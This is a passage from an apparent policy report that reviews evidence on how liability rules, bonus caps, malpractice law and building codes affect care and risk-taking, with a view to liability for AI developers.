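Without liability, participants chose the harmful action 88 percent of the time when it earned them 14 units and 97 percent of the time when it earned them 16. The other four treatments used either strict liability or negligence, with either certain enforcement or a 50 percent chance of it. Under negligence, participants owed compensation only when the harmful action made the group worse off. The table shows how often participants chose the harmful action.

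| Rule | Chance of having to pay | Earns 14 | Earns 16 | Earns 20 | Earns 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100% | 10% | 18% | 83% | 91% |
| Negligence | 100% | 15% | 15% | 94% | 97% |
| Strict liability | 50% | 42% | 64% | 84% | 97% |
| Negligence | 50% | 54% | 75% | 99% | 99% |

Enforcement worked much as theory predicts when it was certain, but better than predicted when participants had only a 50 percent chance of paying 12 units. The expected payment was then 6 units, so the harmful action still earned more on average than the harmless one in every case, and purely selfish participants would have kept choosing it. The actual participants chose it about half the time when it earned 14 units.

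Part of that drop could have happened without any change in attitudes. Weak enforcement cut the injurer's gain from 8 units to 2, and someone who cares a little about others may give up 2 units but not 8. Deffains and colleagues estimate that attitudes changed as well. Without liability, participants treated a unit of uncompensated loss to others as equivalent to losing 0.28 units themselves. The figure rose to 0.37 under negligence and 0.50 under strict liability. When the analysis allowed for differences between individuals, the estimates for the two liability rules were no longer distinguishable, but both remained well above the figure without liability. This counts against the worry that people will treat damages as a fee for the right to do harm.

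Strict liability also deterred some useful actions. When enforcement was certain, participants took the harmful but worthwhile 20-unit option 83 percent of the time under strict liability, compared with 94 percent under negligence. Blame may explain some of this difference. Participants could send each other disapproval points, and they sent them to people who had caused harm regardless of whether the group had gained or the injurer had compensated the victims.

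Other evidence suggests that negligence law influences people through more than the threat of having to pay. Deffains and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Eisenberg and Engel that separated three effects of a negligence rule: it reminded people of a norm, exposed them to formal blame and put them at risk of having to pay. Each reduced harm independently, and the first two worked even when there was no human victim.

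### Dividing liability for an AI device

*AI devices and liability* (Boun My, Jacob and Lefebvre, 2024) tested liability rules for AI directly, in an experiment where participants played an AI provider, a manufacturer that builds the AI into a product, and a consumer who may buy it. Making the provider and the manufacturer liable reduced misconduct by both. Making consumers liable led them to do more to control the risk of an accident, provided the device was only partly autonomous and so left them some control.

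When the device was fully autonomous, consumers could do nothing about the risk, and they were less willing to buy it if the manufacturer was also not liable. Boun My and colleagues conclude that the manufacturer's liability matters most here because it gives buyers confidence in the product. The experiment supports placing liability on those who can still influence the risk, but it involved an ordinary product with an identifiable buyer, which is very different from a general-purpose model that helps a stranger cause a disaster.

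### Bonus caps and cancelled bonuses

Researchers at the Bank of England and the London School of Economics used the same method to test the bonus cap and malus (the cancellation of deferred bonuses), which regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis.

Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018), in *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice?*, asked participants to choose one of six assets, first for an imaginary inheritance and then as an investment manager at an imaginary bank. The second choice could earn them a real cash bonus. One group received a bonus proportional to any positive return, with no penalty for a loss. A second group had the same bonus up to a cap. A third group lost the bonus if the asset made a loss in the following period.

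Participants with the proportional bonus took more risk than they had with their own imaginary money. The cap and malus groups chose high-risk assets less often than the proportional group. The experimenters then paid the bonus only if the return exceeded a high target, as banks commonly do. All three groups moved towards high-risk assets, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019, *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*).

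An invented example shows why a target can undo the other rules. In each period, a safe asset always returns 4 percent, while a risky asset is equally likely to gain 12 percent or lose 8 percent, for an average return of 2 percent. The bonus is $1 for each percentage point of gain, the cap is $5 and the target is 8 percent.

| Bonus rule | Expected bonus, safe asset | Expected bonus, risky asset | Safe asset with target | Risky asset with target |
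|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $4 | $6 | $0 | $6 |
| Capped at $5 | $4 | $2.50 | $0 | $2.50 |
| Malus | $4 | $3 | $0 | $3 |

Either restriction makes the safe asset the better choice for the manager unless there is a target. The safe asset never earns a bonus when the target applies, so the manager then does better with the risky asset under every rule.

The cap may also have led people to put in less effort. Before one of the choices, participants could reveal up to 24 more assets by adding and subtracting five-digit numbers. In the capped group, 19 percent did not attempt a single sum, compared with 9 percent in the proportional group and 7 percent in the malus group. The groups averaged 8.8, 11.5 and 10.3 sums respectively, according to Harris and colleagues. If capped bankers put less work into examining projects, they could choose worse ones and make the bank riskier.

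In an experiment with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that people took more risk when their bonus depended on their performance relative to peers. The bonus cap and malus reduced risk-taking when pay depended only on a participant's own results, but they were much less effective when participants competed. Participants took less risk when the bonus also required their team to avoid a loss, which suggests that regulators should look at the whole pay contract. Rivalry between firms may also increase risk-taking. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to being behind in a race, though it does not test liability.

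Neither bonus experiment tested clawback. Participants in the malus group waited one period of a game to learn whether they would keep the bonus, while a banker may wait years and change jobs in the meantime.

### From a few euros to very large losses

Experiments are good for comparing rules, because the experimenter can change the rule and leave everything else alone. They are less reliable for measuring how much care people would take without any rule. Without liability, participants in Jena took care in half their decisions, but those in Québec and Strasbourg held back only 12 percent of the time when the harmful action earned 14 units. Yet restraint cost about the same in both experiments, roughly 17 to 20 euro cents, and the benefit to others for each unit given up was also similar. Perhaps the Jena students felt more responsible for a victim who could do nothing and might lose everything,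 while in the other experiment everyone could harm everyone else. We can't infer from either figure how often a company would voluntarily spend $200 million on safety.

The odds were also unusually clear. The Jena students knew the exact probabilities and had an on-screen calculator. Someone who never paid for safety had a 23 percent chance of an accident within five rounds, and participants also saw how many accidents 14 others had. A company facing a one in a thousand chance of disaster each year may see no accident in decades and may badly misjudge the odds. Kornhauser and Schotter's participants became less careful over time under strict liability. A long quiet period could plausibly have a similar effect on a company, though none of these experiments tested that.

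The fact that participants decided alone matters more than the fact that they were students. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that an individual's attitude to risk does not translate directly into a company's. A company also has shareholders, lawyers and insurers, and its owners can pay out its money before an accident, as van ’t Veld and colleagues' model predicts. The students in Jena could not move the 40 units out of the victim's reach. But a loophole in a simple game, such as the high bonus target, is likely to matter more in a bank, where people have much more to gain from using it.

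Very large losses are the hardest case to reproduce. The worst accident in Jena caused less than one and a half times the harm the injurer could pay for, while the firm in the worked example could cause ten times what it could pay for. Experimenters could come closer to that ratio by giving the injurer 5 units and the victim 50. Paying 1 unit for safety would then save the injurer only 0.2 units in expected damages, so the theory predicts that nobody would pay. Some people probably would, since half the decisions in Jena were careful even without liability.

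## Medicine: what changes in malpractice law did to care

Since the 1970s, American states have repeatedly changed how much patients can recover from doctors who injure them, usually after a rise in insurance premiums. States acted in different years, and courts later struck down some of the changes. Economists can therefore use the changes as a natural experiment, comparing patients in a state that changed its law with similar patients in states that did not. These comparisons involve professionals and real injuries, but nobody knows the exact odds, whereas the students in Jena did.

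The studies look at whether less liability makes doctors more careless and whether it reduces defensive medicine. Defensive medicine is care that doctors give or refuse in order to avoid lawsuits rather than to benefit the patient, such as ordering an unnecessary scan or turning away a risky patient.

### How a malpractice claim works

Most malpractice disputes are about whether the doctor met the professional standard and whether the treatment caused the injury. The parties rarely dispute whether the doctor owed the patient a duty of care.

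In most fields, a court may find that a whole industry's usual practice is careless. In medicine, American courts have traditionally used the customary practice of competent doctors as the standard of care. A famous exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye doctors liable for failing to test a young woman for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. Few courts followed it. One weakness of the customary standard is that it can include defensive habits. If most doctors order a scan because they fear being sued, a doctor who doesn't order it has departed from custom.

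Few malpractice claims reach trial. *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15* (Wong, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) covers 6,779 closed claims. About two-thirds were dropped, withdrawn or dismissed. Another 22.8 percent settled, for an average of $297,709, and 7.6 percent went to trial.

A doctor's insurer normally pays malpractice damages. Claims seldom exceed the insurance cover, and doctors can pass premiums on to patients through higher fees. Currie and MacLeod (2006) report in *First Do No Harm?* that malpractice insurers set premiums by specialty and area, so a careless obstetrician pays about as much as a careful one nearby. Car insurers, by contrast, use experience rating, which bases each premium on the customer's own record of claims. One reason malpractice insurers don't is that a single doctor faces too few claims for an insurer to learn much from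 them. A large hospital has enough claims to make its record informative.

This is close to the case in Shavell's theory where the insurer cannot observe care and the premium gives the insured no reason to take it. Doctors still fear losing time and reputation to a lawsuit, and insurers must report any payment made for a doctor to a federal database that hospitals can search. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio 2026) cites figures showing that 31 percent of American physicians have faced a malpractice suit during their careers. By those figures, more than 70 percent of the suits ended without payment, so doctors mainly try to avoid being sued at all.

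### How closely claims follow negligence

Liability deters negligence only if negligent doctors are more likely to face claims than careful ones. The Harvard Medical Practice Study tested this with 1984 hospital records from New York State. Reviewers looked for injuries caused by treatment and judged which resulted from negligence. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) then matched a random sample of 31,429 patients with the state's malpractice claims.

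The reviewers identified 280 patients injured by negligence, only eight of whom had filed claims. After weighting the sample to represent the state, Localio and colleagues estimated that 1.53 percent of such patients filed claims, with a margin of error from 0 to 3.2 percent. For most of the claims in the sample, the reviewers found no negligent injury in the patient's records. According to *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, a critique by the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, there were 51 claims in all, of which 26 showed no medical injury and nine showed malpractice.

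Under the multiplier formula from the economic theory, a 1.53 percent chance of a claim would require awards of about 65 times the harm, far more than courts award. A negligence rule can deter with much smaller awards, but only if courts can tell careful doctors from careless ones.

Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, tested how well the system does this once a patient has filed a claim. Physicians reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers and judged whether the patient had been injured and whether a medical error had caused the injury.

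| Reviewers' finding | Claims | Claims paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury caused by error | 889 | 653 | 73% |
| Injury without error | 515 | 145 | 28% |
| No verifiable injury | 37 | 6 | 16% |

About four in five payments went to patients injured by an error. Payments averaged $521,560 when there was an error and $313,205 when there was none. For every dollar of compensation, another 54 cents went to lawyers, experts, courts and other administrative costs. Claims involving errors accounted for 78 percent of these costs, so eliminating claims that involved no error would have saved only a small part of them.

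The two studies are compatible. The Harvard study started with injured patients and found that very few of them claim, while Studdert and colleagues started with claims and found that insurers and courts distinguish fairly well between those with merit and those without. The weak point is the step between injury and claim, because a negligent doctor will probably never be sued by the injured patient, even though a careful doctor may be.

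### Heart patients and births

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied all elderly patients treated in hospital for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990 under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. During those years, some states introduced reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability, such as limits on damages. These reforms cut medical spending by 5 to 9 percent without substantial effects on deaths or complications. If patients did no worse with less treatment, doctors had probably ordered some of the earlier treatment to protect themselves from lawsuits.

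Currie and MacLeod (2008) found a different result for childbirth. They used American birth records from 1989 to 2001 and separately analyzed two reforms that earlier work had often grouped with others.

One malpractice reform was the damage cap, which usually limits compensation for pain and suffering (noneconomic damages) but not for medical bills or lost wages. Suppose a jury awards $300,000 for bills and wages and $1 million for pain, in a state with a $250,000 cap. The cap reduces the total award from $1.3 million to $550,000, and a lawyer's one-third share from about $433,000 to $183,000. If preparing the case costs $200,000, a lawyer would lose money on it and turn it down. A cap can therefore reduce the number of suits as well as the size of awards.

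The other reform limited joint and several liability, also known as the deep pockets rule. Suppose a jury finds a doctor 80 percent responsible for an injury and the hospital 20 percent. Under the old rule, the patient can collect everything from the hospital, which must then try to recover the doctor's share. After the typical reform, a defendant who is less than half to blame owes only their own share, so a doctor's liability depends more on their own conduct.

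| Reform | Caesareans | Preventable complications |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on noneconomic damages | up 5% | up 6% |
| Limit on joint and several liability | down 7% | down 13% |

The fee for a caesarean was roughly double that for a normal delivery, and the operation carries risks. Currie and MacLeod argue that fear of lawsuits had been deterring doctors from performing some unnecessary caesareans. A damage cap reduced that fear, whereas the reform of joint and several liability made doctors more liable for their own mistakes. Neither reform had a measurable effect on the babies' condition at birth.

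Two checks make the interpretation more credible. The reforms had no effect on complications that a doctor can hardly prevent, such as a baby lying feet first. The timing of doctors' responses also fits the law. A new cap did not apply to births before it took effect, and doctors did not change their behaviour in advance. But when a court struck down a cap, the ruling also applied to cases that had begun under the cap, and caesareans fell in the year before the ruling. The effect of caps on complications is less certain than the other findings, because it weakened when Currie and MacLeod left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas.

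Later studies of births have conflicting results. Courtemanche and Garuccio count ten findings that tort reforms reduced intensive procedures, ten that reforms increased them and 30 that showed no clear effect. Some later studies find fewer caesareans among low-risk mothers after caps, the opposite of what we would expect from Currie and MacLeod's explanation.

### Patients who cannot sue

State reforms only reduce liability, but the US military health system allows a comparison with no liability at all. Active-duty personnel cannot sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base. Their family members can sue, even over care at the same hospital, and so can active-duty personnel treated at a civilian hospital.

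In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared the care active-duty patients received on base, where they could not sue, with the care they received off base, where they could. They then subtracted the same difference for patients who could always sue, to remove the ordinary differences between military and civilian hospitals. They also used hospital closures on some bases, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue. The records covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), NBER's summary of the working paper.

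Both methods showed about 5 percent less inpatient spending when patients could not sue. Diagnostic testing was 22 percent lower. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients, but their evidence on outcomes is not conclusive, and they call their evidence on spending suggestive. Military doctors are more often on a salary than civilian doctors, so they gain less from extra procedures, and their active-duty patients are healthier than most people.

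This is the best single piece of evidence that defensive medicine exists. It also suggests how large the effect is, since removing malpractice liability entirely cut hospital spending by about 5%. The two economists also studied births in the same system and found that immunity from suit was associated with more caesareans, consistent with Currie and MacLeod's results.

### Damage caps and injuries in hospital

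Mistakes can seriously harm patients without killing them, so Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied preventable injuries in hospital. They found higher rates after states capped noneconomic damages. The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom described an earlier version of the study in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. That version compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 that did not. Reported injuries rose by 10 to 15 percent in the states with caps. Safety declined gradually, and deaths did not noticeably increase.

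The injury counts come from hospital billing records, which miss many injuries. Zabinski and Black acknowledge that something else may have changed in the five states at about the same time. The result is also surprising, because few injured patients sue and a doctor's claims have little effect on the premium. Hospitals' behavior may explain part of the result. Hospitals face many claims, often bear much of the cost themselves, and can pay for safety measures that no individual doctor controls. A hospital that expects smaller awards has less reason to pay for these measures, and the effects of spending less would appear slowly.

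Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found no such decline after caps. They did find signs that treatment improved when states changed the legal standard to require better care. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement occurred in areas where quality had been low, which makes sense because doctors elsewhere already met the new standard. The legal standard may therefore matter more than how much doctors owe for failing to meet it.

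### Why the studies disagree

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), a review in the medical journal *JAMA*, covers 37 studies from 1990 to 2019. Some studies appear in more than one row of the table.

| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability | Some evidence of an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric outcomes | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
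| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures of quality and safety | 12 | 7 | 5 |

They concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. But counting studies this way can mislead, since a study that could not have detected a realistic effect may find nothing even when there is one.

Deaths illustrate the problem. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 hospital patients die, and that negligence causes a tenth of those deaths. A reform that made negligent deaths 20 percent more common would be a serious failure, but it would raise total deaths by only 2 percent, from 5 to 5.1 per 1,000. Detecting that reliably would take roughly eight million patients in each group, even if nothing else differed between the states. Counts of preventable injuries include far fewer cases that negligence didn't cause, which may be why Zabinski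 and Black found an effect where most studies of mortality did not.

Results also depend on how a study measures liability. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published with the review, point out that 21 of the 37 studies used the number or cost of claims, or insurance premiums. But claims also result from bad care. A hospital with many claims may be improving under strong legal pressure while its record still looks poor because of the mistakes that led to the claims, so the two effects can cancel out. Studies of changes in the law largely avoid this problem, but they have another, which is that doctors often don't know their state's law or that it has changed.

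Three states made it much harder to sue emergency doctors. A 2014 study by Waxman and colleagues, included in Courtemanche and Garuccio's review, found no clear effect on scans, and charges per visit fell in only one of the three. Doctors who judge their legal risk by rumours and colleagues' stories may keep practising defensively long after that risk has fallen.

The reforms also differ. An analysis that groups damage caps with limits on joint and several liability as "tort reform" may average a harmful change with a helpful one and show no overall effect.

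Courtemanche and Garuccio's review of January 2026, which covers more than 100 results, is more favourable to caps. They conclude that caps on noneconomic damages reduce malpractice risk and overall use of care, increase the supply of doctors in some circumstances, and do not worsen patients' outcomes. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from lower liability, paid for the research. The conclusion about malpractice risk is well supported. Among the studies with stronger designs, ten results show that caps or general tort reform reduced malpractice risk, three show no clear effect and none shows an increase.

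Their conclusion about patients is less secure. Most of the results they cite are null, and they warn that a null result may only reflect imprecise data. The exceptions include Zabinski and Black's study and a 2012 study by Cotet, which found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps. They also note that few studies in this field correct for a recently discovered bias that can arise when states adopt a law at different times and its effects vary.

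Malpractice liability probably causes a modest amount of unnecessary care and prevents some non-fatal injuries. Studies of deaths rule out a very large effect on safety but provide little evidence for or against a moderate one. Liability's effects also depend heavily on how doctors earn money. Doctors pay nothing for an extra test that may help them in court, but they risk a lawsuit when they earn a fee from an extra caesarean.

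### How anaesthesia became safer

American anaesthetists made the most successful use of malpractice claims to improve safety, and it did not depend on larger or smaller awards. In the early 1980s they paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine, and viewers of a 1982 television documentary heard that thousands of patients a year would die or suffer brain damage under anaesthesia. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists persuaded insurers to open their files. Anaesthetists read the closed claims, recorded each on a standard form and pooled the results in the Closed Claims Project.

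The same accidents recurred throughout the files. A tube went into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe, or a patient stopped breathing properly, and nobody noticed until the heart was failing. Tinker and colleagues analysed more than a thousand of the claims in 1989 and judged that better monitoring could have prevented about a third of the injuries. Two devices would have been enough in 93 percent of those preventable cases: a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood through a clip on the finger, and a capnometer, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath and so reveals a misplaced tube within a few breaths.

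Harvard's teaching hospitals had already adopted monitoring standards in 1985. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. The national society adopted similar standards in 1986 and later added the new devices. Some insurers offered lower premiums to anaesthetists who used the devices. These discounts avoided the difficulty of rating doctors by their claims, because an insurer can check whether a monitor is in the operating room.

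Anaesthesia became safer, but how much safer is uncertain. The Institute of Medicine's 1999 report *To Err Is Human* said deaths fell from 2 in 10,000 in the early 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 or 300,000, a drop of roughly fortyfold or more. A 2002 review by Lagasse, an anaesthetist, found a rate of about 1 in 13,000 in recent hospital data. The estimates differ partly because researchers define a death due to anaesthesia differently and because some study sicker patients than others.

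It is also unclear how much the monitoring standards contributed. Eichhorn, who helped write the Harvard standards, counted serious accidents among fairly healthy patients at those hospitals. There were ten in 757,000 operations before the standards and one in 244,000 afterwards. With so few accidents, a difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in five. A Danish trial by Moller and colleagues randomly assigned 20,802 patients to surgery with or without a pulse oximeter. Staff with the device noticed far more episodes of low oxygen, but the two groups had similar rates of complications and death. In 2006, Cheney and colleagues reviewed the closed claims and found that the share involving death or brain damage had been falling since 1975, before the devices came into use, and that the trend did not seem to follow their spread.

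People who see liability as the cause point to the timing. The law professors David Hyman and Charles Silver argued in 2005 that high premiums drove anaesthetists to make their work safer, whereas doctors in other specialties concentrated on lobbying for caps on damages. Others give more credit to engineers and to leaders within the profession. Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer in Boston, began collecting reports of mishaps in the 1970s by interviewing staff in confidence, without any lawsuit. Liability probably contributed by making accidents expensive for the whole specialty and by leaving behind thousands of detailed claims files. But other specialties also had high premiums and claims files, and few of them achieved as much, so liability alone cannot explain the improvement.

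### Hospitals that admit mistakes and offer payment

A lawsuit can also discourage doctors from talking about what went wrong. Sage and Underhill write that many physicians experience a malpractice claim as something close to a criminal accusation, which makes them less open. Starting in 2001, the University of Michigan's health system instead investigated injuries it learned of and told patients what it had found. If the care had been unreasonable, it apologised and offered compensation. Otherwise, it explained why the care had been reasonable and defended itself in court if necessary.

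Kachalia and colleagues examined the programme's results in 2010, using claims from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and average monthly liability costs fell by more than half. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also declining elsewhere in Michigan in the later years.

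A 2018 study, also led by Kachalia, compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes with hospitals that did not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and liability got worse at none of them. Openness therefore seems affordable, which answers hospital lawyers' main objection. It is harder to say whether openness prevents injuries, because both studies measured claims and costs, and claims can fall simply because patients feel better treated.

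Michigan had an advantage over many hospitals because it employed its doctors and insured itself. The same organisation paid for a mistake, decided whether to admit it and could change the procedure that had caused it. Where each doctor has a separate insurer, an apology from one insurer may help the patient sue a doctor insured by another. For similar reasons, Sage and Underhill favour making hospitals, rather than individual doctors, primarily liable.

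### What the successes depended on

Anaesthetists could learn from claims because they do much the same thing millions of times a year. A single hospital might see one death from a misplaced breathing tube in a decade and put it down to bad luck, but a national collection of claims contained enough of these deaths to show a pattern. The claims could not be used to work out how often accidents happened, because they left out operations that went well. To calculate that rate, Eichhorn needed the hospitals' own counts of operations.

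The profession could also write down a remedy for the accidents in a page or two, in a form that an outsider could check. Much of medicine has no comparable remedy. A missed diagnosis is usually a matter of judgment, on which experts for each side can honestly disagree. Courts would face the same difficulty in treating AI developers as professionals wherever developers have no settled practice.

Insurers also had to be able to pay. Malpractice claims suit insurance because they are numerous and individually small. The average payment for an error in Studdert and colleagues' sample was about half a million dollars, which an insurer can spread over thousands of doctors. Even so, doctors struggled to find affordable cover in the mid-1970s, the mid-1980s and the early 2000s. In December 2001 the St. Paul Companies, then one of the largest malpractice insurers in the United States, announced that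 it was leaving the business.

Finally, insurers had to share files they normally keep confidential, and the anaesthetists who read them had to publish what they learned without identifying patients or doctors. Learning from claims is also slow. Currie and MacLeod report that claims in the federal database settle an average of six years after the injury, so reviewers mostly study equipment and habits that are several years old. The old files remained useful in anaesthesia because the basic ways patients were harmed changed slowly.

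## Construction: what building codes and builders' liability achieved

Anaesthetists could write their main precautions on a page or two. A building code runs to hundreds of pages, but it too lists precautions that an outsider can check. A large storm or fire gives researchers an unusually good test of the code, because it hits houses built before and after a rule change at the same time, and anyone can count how many of each are still standing.

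### How a code works in practice

California's rules for roofs are a simple example. To earn the top fire rating, Class A, a roofing material must go 90 minutes without catching fire in a laboratory test, after technicians place a burning brand a foot square on it in a strong wind. The code specifies which houses need such a roof. The local building department checks for it before issuing a permit and again on site, where inspectors can order the builder to redo work or stop. A house that passes receives a certificate of occupancy.

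California also requires architects to hold a state licence and pass an extra exam, largely because of the earthquake risk, according to *After the earthquakes* (Turner, 2024), which compares Turkish and American practice. The architect and the structural engineer visit the site regularly during construction.

Most American states and cities base their building codes on model codes that a non-profit body, the International Code Council, revises every three years. *Building Codes Save* (2020), a study by the US disaster agency FEMA, describes the codes' purpose as protecting life and reducing damage up to a defined level of hazard. A building that meets the code may therefore still fail in an event that exceeds that level.

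The biggest revisions to building codes tend to follow disasters. A fire in the Oakland hills killed 25 people in 1991, and California tightened its roofing rules over the next few years. In 2008 it added requirements for walls, windows and vents. Such rules apply mainly to new buildings, so most of the buildings in a city with an excellent code may not meet it.

### Defects that buyers cannot see

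*Corruption kills* (Ambraseys and Bilham, 2011) calls the assembly of a building "a process of concealment". Buyers who cannot tell a strong house from a weak one won't pay more for the strong one, so a builder who spends extra on hidden strength loses money.

A building code helps because a buyer can learn something about a home's hidden parts from the year it was built. *Wildfire risk and home prices* (2026) puts the price premium in California at roughly the cost of meeting a basic set of wildfire protections.

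Liability often can't achieve the same result, because the builder is gone by the time defects appear. Developers commonly set up a separate company for each project, which builds the flats, sells them, passes the profit to its owners and then dissolves. Someone who discovers missing fire barriers ten years later has nobody to sue. This is the judgment-proof problem again, and it arises in much the same way as when tanker owners put each ship in its own company. Time limits made suing even harder in England, where until 2022 residents generally had six years from completion to sue under the main statute on defective homes.

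### Hurricane losses in Florida

Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes in 1992 and exposed two decades of declining construction standards and enforcement in Florida. The state responded with a single statewide code, which took effect in the early 2000s.

*Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) compared ten years of insured wind losses on Florida homes built before and after the statewide code. Seven hurricanes struck the state in those years. *Building for disaster* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, 2021) reports that homes built to the new code suffered 53 percent less damage and that their owners were also less likely to file a claim. Together, the two effects reduced losses by 72 percent.

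The code cost much less than it saved. *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*, from The Journalist's Resource, summarises an earlier version of the study, which estimated that the code added $3,254 to the cost of an average new home and reduced damage by $10,093 within ten years. Estimates of the lifetime benefit range from about $2.40 to almost $8 for each dollar spent, depending on the version of the study and the sample of losses.

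A house built after 2001 also has a newer roof than one built in 1980, and age alone could explain part of the difference. The insurance data were totals for each postal area, which makes it harder to compare similar houses.

A newer building code can be weaker than the one it replaces. *Coastal Building Codes and Hurricane Damage* (Dehring and Halek, 2013) found that after Hurricane Charley in 2004, some coastal houses built under newer state and federal rules had more damage than older houses in similar places. The federal flood rules had allowed weaker foundations and lower floors than the county's earlier code.

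### Wildfires in California

The working paper *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2021) uses records of 55,408 individual single-family homes in the path of 112 wildfires in five western states between 2003 and 2020. Thirty-nine percent of the homes burned down. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the final version of the paper in 2026.

The study compared houses of different ages on the same street in the same fire, which removes most differences in wind, terrain and the fire brigade's response. A Californian house built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a reduction of about 40 percent. The improvement began with houses built soon after the code changes of the 1990s. In areas without wildfire codes, newer houses did not do significantly better than older ones, so age is unlikely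 to explain the Californian result. Public campaigns had encouraged owners in those areas to protect their homes.

The codes also protected neighbouring homes. One older house within 10 metres raised a home's chance of burning down by about 2 percentage points, and two or more raised it by about 3. A neighbouring house built to the code added almost nothing. The effect of older houses disappeared at 30 to 40 metres, about as far as a burning house can easily ignite another.

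This makes it possible to estimate the externality. Baylis and Boomhower estimate that about a third of owners would take the protective measures without a code. Allowing for that, the measures themselves cut a house's chance of burning in a wildfire by 19.5 percentage points. Losing a house costs a total of about $978,000, so the measures save an average of $191,000 each time a fire arrives. They cost $15,660 in a new house and last about 40 years.

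For a house with no close neighbours, the measures pay for themselves if the annual chance of a fire is at least 0.45 percent. With four close neighbours, the threshold falls to 0.27 percent, because the neighbours benefit too. At an annual chance of 0.35 percent, a well-informed owner with four close neighbours would save money by doing nothing, but the street as a whole would lose. The neighbours could in theory sue, but they would have to show which house had set theirs alight.

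Regulation is much cheaper before a house is built than after. Adding the same protection to an existing house costs about $62,760, which is worthwhile only where the danger is extreme.

### What enforcement adds

Each town in Florida enforces the state code itself, some better than others. ISO (2019), a firm that supplies data to insurers, grades towns on how strong their codes are and how well they enforce them. Czajkowski, Simmons and Done (2017) used these grades in *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation of a Statewide Building Code* to separate the effect of the code from that of local enforcement. The statewide code accounted for most of the reduction in losses, and good local enforcement reduced them by a further 15 to 25 percent.

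That is the value of better enforcement in a state where even weak building departments do some checking. Better enforcement may make a much larger difference where officials take bribes. Because poor countries tend to be more corrupt, Ambraseys and Bilham compared each country's corruption with the level expected for its income. They found that about 83 percent of deaths from buildings collapsing in earthquakes between 1980 and 2010 occurred in countries that were more corrupt than expected.

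The figure is less informative than it looks because Ambraseys and Bilham do not report what share of the people in earthquake zones live in those countries. If 80 percent did, it would be unsurprising for 83 percent of the deaths to occur there. A few enormous disasters also dominate the total. The corruption scores began only in 1995 and come from surveys of perceived corruption, and Ambraseys and Bilham acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of corruption from those of poverty. Their more vivid example is that a magnitude 7 earthquake killed at least tens of thousands of people in Haiti in 2010, while another of the same magnitude killed nobody in New Zealand.

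### Turkey's code and its exceptions

On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people in southern Turkey. The country already had a modern seismic code. Mustafa Erdik, an earthquake engineer in Istanbul, told Turner that the code "became decent in 1998", when it came to resemble the American code of the time.

In Kahramanmaraş, one of the worst-hit provinces, about 97 percent of the collapsed buildings predated the new generation of rules, so weak enforcement of those rules cannot explain most of the collapses there. This figure alone is not enough to conclude that the new rules worked, because it also depends on how many of the province's buildings were old.

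Many newer buildings also fell. One was the Rönesans Rezidans, an apartment block from 2011 whose materials probably met the code but whose design had serious flaws. Erdik said that anyone with a four-year engineering degree can sign off on any project in Turkey.

A 2001 law introduced inspection by private firms in 19 provinces, but Sahin and Elghazouli note that it did not reach the whole country until 2011. Until recently, the contractor also chose and paid the firm that inspected the work, according to the German broadcaster DW. A firm that found too many faults could therefore expect to lose customers.

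Turkish governments also forgave violations afterwards. The Baker Institute's *Lessons From the 2023 Kahramanmaraş Earthquake* counts more than ten construction amnesties since 2001. Owners could have violations forgiven without bringing the building up to code, Hubbard, Harman and Timur (2023) reported in *Amnesty in Turkey for Construction Violations Is Scrutinized After Quake*. In 2018 the responsible ministry estimated that over half of Turkey's buildings, almost 13 million, broke the rules, according to *Turkey earthquake anger at building standards grows*, a BBC report on MyJoyOnline. A builder who expects another amnesty has little reason to obey the code.

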